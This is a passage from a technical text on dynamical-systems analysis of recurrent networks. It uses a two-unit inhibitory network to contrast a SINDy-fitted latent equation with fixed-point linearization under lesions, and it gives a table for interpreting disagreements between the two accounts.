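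Agreement on all these points can still be misleading, as a worked example with two units that inhibit each other shows:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 - w\tanh x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 - 2\tanh x_1 .$$

With $w = 2$, the network stores one bit. It has attractors at $(1.92, -1.92)$ and $(-1.92, 1.92)$ and a saddle at the origin. Trajectories that start off the line $x_1 = -x_2$ settle towards it, so $\eta = (x_1 - x_2)/2$ is a natural latent variable. On the line,

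$$\dot\eta = -\eta + 2\tanh\eta .$$

This is the equation of the single tanh unit, and SINDy recovers it exactly if its library contains tanh. The equation's zeros match the network's three fixed points, and its slopes at those zeros match the fixed points' eigenvalues along the line. The sign of $\eta$ correctly predicts which memory the network reaches from every starting state.

Lowering $w$ weakens the connection from the second unit to the first. If the analyst keeps $\eta$ and assumes that the state stays on the line, the coefficient of $\tanh\eta$ becomes $1 + w/2$. This is above 1 for any positive $w$, so the equation predicts that the bit always survives. At $w = 0.4$, it puts the memories at $\eta = \pm0.79$. But the network's eigenvalues at the origin are $-1 \pm \sqrt{2w}$. Once $w$ falls below 0.5, both are negative, the origin becomes the only attractor, and the network loses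 the bit. The equation fails because lowering $w$ moves the state off the line, where $\eta$ alone no longer determines the motion.

Linearization therefore tends to do better on lesion tests, because the Jacobian contains the weights and a fitted latent equation usually does not. A reduced model can also pass if it keeps a link to individual units, as LINT did in its inactivation tests. The linear prediction is exact in this example because the origin stays a fixed point for every $w$. Usually a lesion moves the fixed points and changes the slopes of the units, so the analyst has to repeat the fixed-point search with the new weights. The analyst should write down each account's prediction before running the lesioned network, because refitting the equation afterwards would hide a failed prediction.

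The table sets out how to read the disagreements.

| What the analyst finds | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The network has a fixed point in the sampled region, but the equation has no zero there | The equation or its latent variables |
| The equation has a zero where the network is moving fast | The equation or its latent variables |
| A search started from one of the equation's zeros finds a fixed point missing from the list | The completeness of the list |
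| States with the same latent variables move differently along those variables | The latent variables |
| The equation predicts which pushes switch the memory, but the linear systems do not | The list as an account of switching |
| A push along the supposed memory direction decays within the trial | The linear account of storage |
| A lesion has an effect that only one account predicted | The other account's description of the mechanism |

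The sparse equation and the linearization can disagree and still both be right about the task. This can happen when the equation has a fixed point where the network has only a slow point, and the network's state drifts negligibly there during a trial. If the explanation also claims to cover longer delays, the analyst can check which account is right by running the network for longer.
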